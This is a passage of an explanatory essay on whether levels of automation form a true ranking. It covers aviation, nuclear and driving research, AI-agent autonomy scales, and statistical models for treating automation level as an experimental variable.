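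Each of these scales can be valid for questions about the attribute it ranks. A researcher who ranks designs by how much control the pilot keeps can ask whether pilots with less control notice fewer faults. But the researcher can't infer from this ranking that pilots with less control also have less to do.

### Merging levels

Another repair is to use fewer levels, so that designs that are hard to rank fall into the same one. This works for Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, where the only unranked pairs are 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. Merging 3 with 4, and merging 6, 7 and 8, produces seven groups in a clear order. However, level 8 ranks above level 6, and the merged scale no longer shows that difference.

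Endsley's slides reduce the levels to five: manual work, help with carrying out actions, help with decisions, supervisory control and full automation. Designers set the level separately for each function, and it can change over time. The order makes sense if each level keeps the help from the level below. But an ordinary autopilot carries out actions without helping to choose them, and a program that only suggests routes helps choose an action without carrying it out. Merging levels settles conflicts between designs already listed, but it can't rank every possible design.

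Coarse levels also have unclear boundaries. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) examines three levels that the FAA has used to describe the future of small passenger aircraft in cities.

- *Human within the loop*: the person always controls the systems directly.
- *Human on the loop*: the person supervises actively and can take full control at will.
- *Human over the loop*: the person monitors passively, and the automation indicates when to act and how.

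Kaliardos, who works at the FAA, points out that today's airliners fit more than one of these descriptions. Pilots switch on the automation and take over when they like, which puts them on the loop. They also act when an alert prompts them to, which sounds like being over the loop. The definitions don't make clear whether a person over the loop may step in without an alert.

Such gaps matter more in rules than in a description of how aircraft might develop, where they do little harm. Kaliardos notes that an advisory committee on drones appears to recommend using similar levels to determine pilots' qualifications and the equipment an aircraft must carry. The training a pilot needs could then depend on an unclear boundary between levels.

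### A scale for each function

A designer can avoid many conflicts by giving each function its own scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did this in 2000 for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An aircraft might then have a high level for analysing the weather and a low one for choosing a route. This describes the aircraft better than one number does, but it gives no overall ranking.

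Christopher Wickens has defended a way to restore a single ranking, the *degree of automation*, which counts both higher levels and later stages of information processing as more automation. Automating a decision therefore counts for more than automating the analysis behind it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. One such simplification, in the NASA slides, reduces the four stages to two: working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it.

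A design that keeps the same automation at the early stages and adds more at a later one clearly has a higher degree of automation. When one design has more automation early and another has more late, their order again depends on the choice of weights.

Christopher Miller, another contributor to the 2018 exchange, argued that even a separate scale for each function is too coarse. His counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter. A single level misrepresents the filter as a whole and can misrepresent even one stage of one of its components.

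Suppose a filter receives 100 messages. It leaves 80 in the inbox for the user to handle, which is roughly level 1 on the condensed list. It moves 15 to a junk folder that the user can check, which is close to level 8. It deletes the other 5 because they contain viruses and does not tell the user, which is level 10. The same component performs the same function each time, deciding where a message goes. The median level is 1, which does not reflect the deletions. The mean is 2.5, which falls between two levels at which the computer presents options to the user, something the filter never does.

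A designer could fix this by splitting the function again, with one scale for junk and another for viruses. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear simulator experiments on transparency, accept that researchers could use many scales or let the level vary with the circumstances. But they warn that the result would describe one unique situation after another. Designers want general predictions, which a separate scale for every situation doesn't provide.

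According to Kaliardos, when the FAA approves a new aircraft, specialists may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions, including how each one works, what the pilot has to do and how it affects the others. They don't use categories of automation, because categories hide details that matter for safety. That is reasonable for approving one aircraft, but a researcher comparing thirty experiments can't examine each one in that much detail and still hope to find a simple rule.

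Miller agreed that levels can be very useful when they remove confusing detail and leave the important causes visible. But he argued that nobody yet knows enough about how people and automation interact to tell which details can safely be removed. In his view, the better models that Kaber wanted have to come before a good set of levels.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who wrote *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the idea of more and less automation but puts human control on a separate axis. A phone camera can be high in both automation and human control. It sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the person frames the picture, sees the result on the screen and decides when to take it. A music box is low in both, because it does one simple thing and the listener can barely change it.

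With two axes, a designer can look for a change that increases human control without changing the automation. For example, making a route planner's suggestion non-binding gives the pilot more control, while the planner's calculations stay the same.

Shneiderman's framework drops the assumption that more automation means less human control, but it still ranks systems along each axis. The human control axis has the same difficulty as the original list, because anyone measuring control still has to combine several things, such as vetoes and reports, into one number.

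### Organisations that gave up levels

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that several airlines had policies that rigidly defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, several of the airlines concluded that the definitions were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist" and revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

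The hierarchy failed because pilots can select the features of the automatic flight system independently. The *autopilot* moves the flight controls, the *autothrottle* sets engine power, the *flight director* shows the pilot which way to steer, and the *flight management system* holds the planned route. If each of the four can be on or off, there are 16 combinations. If each level adds one feature to those already on, the ranking has only five levels and omits 11 of the combinations. Of the 120 possible pairs of combinations, 55 are incomparable, meaning that each combination has a feature on that the other has off. A real aircraft may not allow every combination, but the problem remains as long as pilots can use either the autopilot or the autothrottle without the other.

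Some airline policies required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances. A pilot choosing between the autopilot alone and the autothrottle alone can't follow such a policy, because neither is higher.

Under other policies, confused pilots were supposed to switch everything off and fly manually until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple. In some aircraft and situations, it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic engine control on. Disconnecting either system alone reduces the automation, so "go down a level" doesn't specify which one to disconnect.

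The working group based its finding on interviews and other references and doesn't say how many airlines changed their minds, so it's hard to know how common the experience was. The argument doesn't depend on that number, though, since anyone can check whether the features work independently.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report that engineers in oil drilling rejected the levels. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, reviewed Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's. A technical group on drilling automation had been discussing them over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. He told Jamieson that the group considered it an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose". This is weak evidence because it comes from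 one workshop and is reported by critics of levels, but the engineers had spent some time on the idea.

#### The case for starting again

Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to consider abandoning levels. They argue that after 65 years of work, levels still don't reliably predict how people will perform in complex jobs, and they doubt that pooled results from simpler tasks make up for this. They suspect that the concept is at fault, so adding detail to it won't help. They answer the objection that human factors researchers have nothing better to offer by arguing that a theory can be wrong even if nobody has a replacement.

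They also think levels lead designers to ask too few questions. While working on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automatic systems, each responsible for one part of the plant, or with a single system that represented them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either decision in the research on levels.

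These are good reasons not to rely on levels when designing a nuclear plant, but poor prediction doesn't show that the levels have no order. The floors of a building are in order even if the floor number doesn't predict how much the tenants earn. Jamieson and Skraaning object to the order itself because industrial plants have the same problem as the airlines, with more parts. Plants combine automatic protections, controllers, scripts and programs, and assigning the whole combination to one level is guesswork.

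Thomas Sheridan, who introduced the levels with Verplank, argued in the 2018 exchange that turning the division of work between people and automation into a science "may be an unachievable objective" (quoted by EE World). He expected the design of large systems to keep depending mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

Among the other contributors, Neelam Naikar objected, according to Kaber's summary, that levels record who does each task but not who is able to do it, which matters when people and machines swap tasks during the work. John Lee wanted designers to map the whole network of people and machines around a system, because other machines may compete for the same resources. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

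After reviewing these replies, Kaber recommended using several of the methods in sequence. A designer would first use levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then use other methods to work out the details. The levels don't have to be in order for that first step, because the designer uses them only as a list of possibilities.

### Levels of driving automation

The best-known levels of automation outside human factors research are the six levels of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering standards organisation SAE International. The standard, as quoted by Kaliardos, describes them as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". On that wording, the levels classify what a system does and don't set requirements, so a higher number doesn't mean a better or safer car.

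A higher number could still mean more automation. The table below paraphrases what the system does at each level.

| SAE level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neither steers nor controls speed for any length of time |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road |
| 3 | Also watches the road, but may ask the driver to take over |
| 4 | Also copes if the driver doesn't take over |
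| 5 | Does all of this in any conditions a human driver could manage |

Each step up adds something to the system's job and takes nothing away, so the levels form a single ranking as long as the driving conditions stay the same. In this respect they are better ordered than Endsley and Kaber's ten levels.

A single ranking is hard to apply to actual vehicles. Level 1 includes cars that automate only steering and cars that automate only speed control, and neither kind is more automated than the other. Vehicles also differ in where their automation works. A Level 4 shuttle might drive itself along just one street, while a Level 2 car does less of the driving but helps its driver on every motorway in the country.

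Kaliardos shows how many distinctions the six levels leave out. The three main driving tasks are controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for failures, which makes six combinations. Each combination may also require someone to assess whether the conditions are suitable, which makes 12. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. A person or a machine could handle each of the 24, but the levels cover only six of the possible arrangements. Kaliardos accepts that this may be adequate for helping engineers talk to one another, but points out that the standard needs many notes and examples to explain the levels.

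Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition of the standard also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both affect a car's speed or steering. These systems intervene briefly, whereas the levels describe systems that keep driving for a period of time. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a crash can therefore be at Level 0, while a car with cruise control that follows the vehicle in front, but no emergency braking, is at Level 1, even though only the Level 0 car can take this critical action without the driver's approval.

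In 2018, Kaber proposed more detailed descriptions of levels of automation, using the SAE levels as his example. In his version, people do more at Level 3 than in the standard, especially in navigating and in monitoring the surroundings and the system. Drivers would then keep some of the monitoring that they lose at Level 3 in the standard, which would remove part of the reason for ranking Level 3 above Level 2.

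Replacing the levels with something more helpful to drivers has also proved difficult. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of categories written for consumers and surveys that tested whether people interpreted them more accurately than the six SAE levels. The new categories had mixed benefits.

### Levels for AI agents

Researchers have recently proposed many sets of levels for AI agents, often citing Sheridan and Verplank or the SAE standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by one attribute, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

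They illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user asks it for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2, the user and agent agree a plan and divide the work. At level 3, the agent plans and does the research, consulting the user about what to explore. The example separates autonomy from ability well because only the arrangement between user and agent changes, though that arrangement has several parts.

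| | Level 1: operator | Level 2: collaborator | Level 3: consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the planning | The user | Both | The agent |
| Can the user take over the agent's work? | The user is in charge throughout | Yes, at any time | Perhaps not |
| Can the user edit the agent's output? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only by asking for changes |
| Communication | Mostly when the user wants help | The most frequent of any level | Feedback, preferences and general guidance |

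Moving from level 2 to level 3 gives the agent the lead in planning, and may also remove the user's ability to take over and to edit the work directly. A developer could easily make only the first change. The agent would then plan a week of research by itself, but the user could still take over or rewrite a paragraph at any moment. This agent is more autonomous than a level 2 agent and less autonomous than a level 3 agent without those controls, but a five-level list has no number between 2 and 3.

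From level 1 to level 2, the user gives up some of the planning but communicates with the agent much more. If communication counts as involvement, it is unclear whether the user is less involved overall. The order holds if involvement means directing and doing the work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that involvement is "multifaceted" and ranges from direct control to light supervision, so a single definition of autonomy still leaves several things to rank.

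*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to classify risk. At level 4, the agent contacts the user only when a specified risk requires approval, and at level 5 the user can only monitor. The framework holds that higher levels need more rigorous governance. That is sensible when agents can do the same things, but Feng and colleagues describe two agents whose capabilities differ. One has only a calculator and runs continuously without supervision, while the other has many tools and asks its user for feedback. The first has more autonomy, but the second can affect much more. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy and *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, as separate things to govern.

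#### When asking for help raises the level

Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) defines a scale from L0 to L5 that conflicts with Feng and colleagues' on what makes an agent more autonomous. At L3, the agent can decide when to hand control back to a human, which it can't do at L2.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's scale to agents that could send e-mail, run commands on a computer and manage files. It places them at L2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over. If a developer fixed this and an agent began to return difficult tasks to its owner, it would move up to L3. On a scale of user involvement, it might move down, because the owner would have more to do. An agent rises on Mirsky's scale when it gains this ability, whereas the other scale measures how much the agent leaves to the user. The reporting levels of the condensed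 list have the same problem.

#### Levels built from tasks

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 416 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It defines five levels of automation and assigns each task to one of the lowest four.

| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | The agent plans the actions instead of following the user's step-by-step commands |
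| L2 to L3 | Conditions become unpredictable, and the user no longer has to monitor |
| L3 to L4 | The agent breaks a large goal into parts and coordinates work across applications |
| L4 to L5 | The agent starts tasks without instructions and learns the user's needs over time |

The step from L1 to L2 comes closest to changing only one thing. The step from L2 to L3 changes both the user's job and the environment, although the two could change separately. A user could stop watching an agent in a predictable environment or keep watching one in an unpredictable environment. Starting tasks without instructions, which defines L5, doesn't require the skills of L4. For example, a program that notices a full disk and offers to empty the bin acts without instructions, but its job is very simple.

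If the levels also rank difficulty, success should fall as the level rises. People's success rate did fall, from 96% on L1 tasks to 75% at L2, 65% at L3 and 60% at L4, but three of the ten AI systems did better at L2 than at L1.

| System | Success at L1 | Success at L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Aguvis-7B, with GPT-4o planning | 4.0% | 4.7% |

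L1 had only 25 tasks, so one more success would have added four percentage points and removed any of these differences. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the order is wrong. They are also weak evidence of what agents can do now, because they come from models of early 2025.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of the failures is more useful. L1 mainly tests whether an agent can find the right place on the screen and click it. The general-purpose models were poor at this and tended to type commands or web addresses instead, while some specialised models were much better. L2 also tests planning and knowledge. An agent can choose the right action but click in the wrong place, so doing well at a higher level doesn't guarantee doing well at a lower one.

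The benchmark's second axis measures how broad an agent's abilities are: one kind of task, several kinds within a domain such as office work, or most areas of everyday computer use. An agent that handles only complicated calendar work ranks lower on this axis than one that manages simple tasks everywhere, but higher on the first axis. Chen and colleagues present the two axes as a matrix and don't combine them into a single level.

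#### Keeping the dimensions apart

Several schemes from 2026 also use more than one dimension. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for how much autonomy an organisation allows it. The capability level informs the permitted level but doesn't determine it, so an organisation can restrict a very capable agent without giving it a low capability level.

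*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions, each with three subdimensions. Even within one dimension, the order makes sense as a ranking of self-directed behaviour but would be misleading as a ranking of ability. A chatbot that answers only when someone writes to it is at level 1. A program that sends e-mails on a fixed schedule may be far simpler, but it is at level 2 because it acts without waiting for a message.

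*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds a single five-level scale, AL0 to AL4, from four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into parts, starting it and changing how the people and AI systems work together. If an agent either has or lacks each kind, and each level must add at least one kind to those of the level below, the scale can have at most five levels. Having more would require finer distinctions or ranking designs that each include a kind of authority the other lacks.

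AL0 to AL4 are ordered if each level keeps the authorities of the one below and adds another. Other combinations of authorities are still possible, as with the four features of an automatic flight system. One coding agent might have authority to start fixing a bug when it notices one, but have to follow a fixed procedure. Another might have to wait for a request, but have authority to divide the work as it likes. To compare them, an organisation needs to know which authorities each one has.

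## Using level as a variable in an experiment

A researcher who tests people with designs at several levels of automation has to decide how to enter those levels in the statistical analysis. If four groups work at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7, the researcher can treat the levels as four separate conditions, as four conditions in a known order, or as the numbers 1, 4, 5 and 7.

| How the analysis treats the levels | What it assumes | What a significant result means |
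|---|---|---|
| Unordered conditions | Only that the designs differ | The average outcome is not the same in every condition |
| Ordered conditions | The researcher has the right order | The outcome tends to rise, or to fall, along that order |
| Numbers | The distances between levels are also right | The outcome tends to change as the numbers increase, by an amount that depends on the numbering |

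The rows correspond to Stevens's nominal, ordinal and interval scales, so renumbering the levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4 would change only the interval analysis.

The usual method for unordered conditions is *analysis of variance*. Its F-test compares the differences between the conditions with the variation among people in the same condition. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, planned this kind of analysis for an experiment in which private pilots would fly a simulated MD-11 airliner at five of Endsley and Kaber's levels. If the F-test was significant, Kaber would compare the levels in pairs and explain the results by what the pilot and the automation each did. The five levels included levels 3 and 4, which the functions don't put in a definite order, but the planned analysis didn't depend on the order of the levels.

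Assuming an order makes it easier to detect a steady trend, because small differences in the same direction add up. It can also hide an effect. If performance rises from level 1 to level 4 and then falls back, a trend test may miss a clear difference that an F-test detects. A significant trend also doesn't mean that every step up improved the outcome, since one large step can produce the trend.

### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

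Kaber and Endsley compared all ten of their levels in an experiment. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The operator earned rewards for eliminating these targets and incurred a penalty for each one that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, and a half-finished elimination earned nothing, so the task required planning which targets to deal with first.

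Thirty university students completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation "failed" three times at random intervals, and the student had to do everything by hand for a minute. This measured *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation stops working. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and measured situation awareness by asking what was on the display, what it meant and what would happen next.

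| Outcome | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the operator dealt with | Levels 2 and 3 | Manual control did much worse; levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 also fell below levels 2 and 3 |
| Targets that reached the centre | Fewest at levels 7 and 8 | Most at level 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | Levels where the human took part in implementing | Levels 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of the current situation | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | Levels 1 to 5, and level 7 |

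No single level is best on every outcome. In the first row, output rises from level 1 to levels 2 and 3 and then falls, so neither more nor less automation is always better. Reordering the levels wouldn't remove the fall, because level 5 dominates level 3 and level 3 dominates level 1, which keeps level 3 between the other two, with the highest output of the three.

The functions explain the pattern better. At levels 2 and 3, the computer helps implement the choices, but the human still generates all the options. At levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, the human and the computer generate options together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that performance was significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone, so sharing this function did not produce performance between the two.

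To test one function at a time, we can look for pairs of levels that differ only in that function. There are 12 such pairs among the 45.

| Function that differs | Pairs of levels |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | 9 and 10 |
| Generating | 2 and 4; 3 and 5; 3 and 7; 5 and 7; 8 and 9 |
| Selecting | 5 and 6; 5 and 8; 6 and 8; 7 and 9 |
| Implementing | 2 and 3; 4 and 5 |

Who selected the option made little difference to output. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference between level 6, where the human and the computer select jointly, and either level 5, where the human selects, or level 8, where the computer does. They also found no significant difference between level 7, where the human selects, and level 9, where the computer does. The levels in each comparison differ only in who selects.

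The evidence that output rose because the computer helped with implementing is less conclusive. Level 1 is not in any of the 12 pairs, because the computer starts to help with both monitoring and implementing at level 2. Some of the improvement over manual control could therefore have come from the help with monitoring. That seems unlikely in a task where the targets are in plain view and someone has to eliminate them one by one, but comparing these levels can't rule it out.

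Situation awareness differed significantly between levels only on the questions about what the current situation meant. Students understood the situation better at every level where the computer took part in selecting than at any level where the human selected alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting took time the students needed for watching the targets. Level 7 interrupts the rise in understanding in the published numbering, but not in the orders that put it below level 6. Whether situation awareness rises steadily with the level therefore depends on the order chosen for levels 6 and 7, which the functions do not determine.

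When students returned to manual control, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer targets after working at levels 3 and 8, where they had queued up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about future targets and ignoring present ones. The computer also did all the implementing at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so the way the table divides the four functions doesn't by itself explain why levels 3 and 8 were the worst.

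The experiment was small for ten conditions. Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120. Divided evenly, that is 12 trials per level, only six of them with failures. A sample that size can show large effects but could miss a moderate one, so the finding that selecting made little difference is weaker.

*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes another experiment with 30 people, who controlled a similar simulation while also monitoring a gauge. It compared five of the levels and varied how much of the time the automation was on. Level 3 again gave the best overall performance. But the effect of the level depended on the schedule. Keeping the automation on all the time was best overall, but not for level 3. A ranking of levels from one schedule might not hold for another.

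### Nuclear operators and automated procedures

Skraaning and Jamieson analysed an experiment that gives more support to treating level as ordered. Licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic plant simulator with a computerised system that helped them follow procedures. They worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides, report F(3, 63) = 2.68 and p = 0.05 for situation awareness, with an effect size of 0.30. The effect size is *partial eta-squared*, the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the analysis has set aside the other effects. It can be recovered from an F-test as follows:

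partial η² = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

That is much less than 0.30, so the two figures must come from different tests. Jamieson and Skraaning explain in a footnote to their argument against levels that the larger figure belongs to a *linear contrast* across the four conditions. The other two effect sizes on the slides, 0.41 for how well people and automation cooperated and 0.20 for feeling out of touch with the process, do match their F-tests.

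A linear contrast multiplies the four means by −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds the results. A total far from zero indicates an upward or downward trend. In this design, the contrast would normally have 1 and 21 degrees of freedom, so a partial eta-squared of 0.30 implies an F of about 9 and a p-value of about 0.007. The same data are borderline evidence that the conditions differ at all and fairly strong evidence of a trend, if the researchers chose the contrast before looking at the means. The contrast is more sensitive because it tests for one pattern instead of any difference.

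The weights are equally spaced, but a significant contrast doesn't show that the steps are equal. Suppose the mean scores were 50, 50, 50 and 60. The contrast is −150 − 50 + 50 + 180 = 30, and a straight line accounts for 60% of the variation between the means, even though the mean doesn't change over the first two steps. The nuclear result supports the claim that situation awareness tended to rise with more automation of the procedures, but not a claim about how much it rose per level.

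Even the rise is open to dispute. It contradicts the *lumberjack effect*, the prediction that more automation leads to worse situation awareness and a larger drop in performance when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the operators rated how important various plant measurements were, which is different from knowing their current values. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The rating may also partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

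Wickens and colleagues also point out that the procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the automation was still available to help the operators respond. This is a strong objection to using the experiment against the lumberjack effect. It matters less to whether the conditions are ordered, because they could be ordered even though the plant failed instead of the automation.

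Operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts, although their situation awareness scores showed the opposite trend. The experiment found no effect of level on task performance or workload, but Wickens and colleagues note that, with only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it may have been too small to detect one. An order of levels that fits one outcome may therefore not fit another, even with the same operators and the same four designs.

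#### When researchers can't agree on the level

The procedure experiment had the advantage that its designers built the four conditions to be different degrees of the same thing. Jamieson and Skraaning describe an earlier nuclear experiment, from 1998, that lacked this advantage. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification against data on what the automatic devices had done in each scenario.

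One index was the number of times controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, minus the number of times people had to take over from them. Others added up how long the automation was active, combined times with counts, or scored each kind of device separately. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the index, and no index reproduced the experts' classification.

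The scenarios also involved different work, which the researchers had accepted for the sake of realism. If operators did worse in a scenario with high automation, the cause could have been either the automation or a harder job. No statistical model can separate the two, so the 1998 experiment is poor evidence for or against levels.

### How the numbering changes the slope

Many researchers enter the level in a regression as a number. Suppose four groups work at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7 on a list of levels and score 10, 12, 18 and 19 on average. One researcher numbers the groups 1 to 4 in order of level, and another uses the level numbers.

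| | Numbers for the four groups | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rank | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| By level number | 1, 4, 5, 7 | 1.6 | 0.83 |

R-squared is the share of the variation between the four means that the straight line accounts for. With ranks, the slope is 16.5 / 5 = 3.3. To get the numerator, multiply each group's rank distance from the average rank by its score distance from the average score, then add up the four products. The denominator is the sum of the squared rank distances. With level numbers instead of ranks, the same calculation for the same people, designs and scores gives 30.25 / 18.75 = 1.6.

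The ranks' better fit does not show that they are the better numbering. The numbers 10, 12, 18 and 19 also preserve the order of the four levels, and they give a slope of 1 and an R-squared of exactly 1, because any rising set of means falls on a straight line if the levels are spaced to match it. At the other extreme, a numbering that puts level 7 very far from the other three lowers R-squared to about 0.41. Numberings that preserve the order can produce any value in between, so a good fit depends on the numbering as much as on the automation.

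The slope by rank also depends on which levels the researcher happened to test. Without the second group, the ranks would be 1, 2 and 3, and the slope would rise from 3.3 to 4.5, even though the remaining designs were unchanged. The slope by level number would change only from 1.61 to 1.57, but this stability means little because it depends on the gaps in the printed list, which weren't based on measurements.

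Predictions have the same weakness. The line fitted to the level numbers predicts a score of 17.6 at level 6. If scores rise with the level, the score at level 6 should lie between 18 and 19, the mean scores at levels 5 and 7. The prediction falls below that range because the straight line has to miss some of the means it was fitted to.

Moving up one level adds a new kind of help at one point on the list and removes a report at another, so neither 3.3 nor 1.6 is a property of automation. The number of grams a spring supports per centimetre of stretch can be a property of the spring because a centimetre is the same length everywhere along a ruler.

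### Models that don't need equal steps

The same four means can illustrate four other models. In each equation, *y* is one person's score and *e* is the difference between that score and the model's prediction.

#### A separate mean for each level

*y* = μₖ + *e*

Here μₖ is the mean score at level *k*. The model estimates the four means as 10, 12, 18 and 19 and does not use the order or spacing of the levels. It suits an experiment that compares a few real designs to find which one works best, and it is the safest choice when the order is in doubt. It is needed for Endsley and Kaber's output results, because a straight line would have averaged the rise and the fall.

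The model can't predict results for untested designs. It also needs many participants, because data from one level don't help estimate the mean at another.

#### Differences between adjacent levels

*y* = μ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … + δₖ + *e*

Each δ is the change in the mean from one tested level to the next, and the sum runs up to the person's own level. For the lowest level there are no δs to add. In the example, μ₁ is 10 and the three changes are 2, 6 and 1. The equation makes the same predictions as the separate means, but the δs make it easier to see which step mattered.

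This suits a chain in which each step changes one thing, such as levels 4 to 7 of the condensed list, which differ only in who starts the action. The step from level 3 to level 4 of Endsley and Kaber's list changes two functions, and the δ for such a step combines the effects of both changes.

The number of participants needed rises quickly. The figures below assume that each person works at only one level, that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and that the comparisons together have a 5% risk of a false positive.

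| Design | Comparisons | People per level | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 1 | 63 | 126 |
| Four levels, adjacent steps | 3 | 84 | 336 |
| Four levels, all pairs | 6 | 97 | 388 |
| Ten levels, adjacent steps | 9 | 105 | 1,050 |
| Ten levels, all pairs | 45 | 135 | 1,350 |

Testing for a straight-line trend can need far fewer people than these. If each of the three steps between four levels is half a standard deviation, a test of the slope needs only about 7 people per level, or 28 in total. If only the last step has an effect, the test needs about 70 per level, and a significant slope would wrongly suggest that the earlier steps helped too.

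An experiment usually needs fewer participants if each person works at every level, because the comparison no longer includes differences between people. But people learn as they go, and someone who has just worked at level 7 may approach level 1 differently. Researchers can vary the order of the levels to balance out ordinary practice effects, but this doesn't undo what a person has learned from seeing the automation fail.

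#### Monotonic effects

An effect is *monotonic* if it never changes direction, so that the outcome only rises or only falls as the level goes up. Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, assume this and let the data determine the size of each step. For one predictor, the model is:

*y* = β₀ + *bD*(ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζₓ) + *e*

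*x* numbers the tested levels from 0 for the lowest to *D*, the number of steps, for the highest. β₀ is the mean at the lowest level. Each ζ is the share of the total change that happens at one step. The shares can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The average change per step is *b*, which can be positive or negative, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the direction of the effect in advance.

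The example has three steps and a total change of 9, so *b* is 3. The shares are 2/9, 6/9 and 1/9, so two thirds of the improvement comes between levels 4 and 5. For the group at level 5, the model gives 10 + 3 × 3 × (2/9 + 6/9) = 18, as it should.

The average step, *b*, still depends on which levels the researcher tested. Without the group at level 4, *b* would be 4.5, but the total, *bD*, would still be 9. The total is therefore the better figure to report, along with the two designs at the ends.

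The documentation of brms, an R package that fits these models, compares a straight line, a monotonic model and a model with four separate means on the same artificial data. The data cover 100 people in four income brackets, with average life satisfaction set to 30, 60, 70 and 75. The straight line and the monotonic model estimate almost the same average step between brackets, 14.4 and 14.7. But the monotonic model correctly places about two thirds of the rise at the first step, while the line spreads it evenly. The line is also much worse at predicting people left out of the fit. The model with separate means predicts them about as well as the monotonic one, so the gain comes from dropping the equal spacing rather than from knowing the order.

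Bürkner and Charpentier ran larger simulations, with 50, 200 or 1,000 observations. When the true effect was a straight line, the linear model predicted best and the monotonic model came close. When the effect was monotonic but uneven, the monotonic model predicted at least as well as all the alternatives. When the effect changed direction, the monotonic model did worse than models that don't assume an order.

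That last result matters for levels of automation. Suppose three equally large groups average 10, 16 and 12 on an ordered set of designs. The closest rising pattern is 10, 14 and 14, so the model would hide that the middle design was best. Researchers can check for this by also fitting separate means and seeing whether they predict better. An effect can also look monotonic until another variable enters the model, as Bürkner and Charpentier found when they made this comparison with data from 420 patients with chronic pain. Greater difficulty moving around went with steadily worse physical health, but not once the model also included difficulty walking. Separate categories then predicted slightly better, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

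With few participants, the model's estimates also depend on its starting assumptions. By default, it treats every division of the total change among the steps as equally likely, so the steps are equal on average before the data are included. A small experiment may therefore produce fairly equal steps because the data did little to move the estimates away from that average.

Monotonic models suit designs that form a chain, when there is good reason to expect the outcome to only rise or only fall along it. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) presents a version for outcomes that are themselves ordered categories, such as a workload rating of low, medium or high. The model restricts the effects of an ordered predictor to one direction, as a compromise between ignoring the predictor's order and treating it as a number.

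None of these models can determine the right order for incomparable designs. A researcher using all of Endsley and Kaber's levels could fit the model once for each of the six orders the functions allow and report how much the results differ. Picking the order that fits best and then presenting the rise as a finding would be circular.

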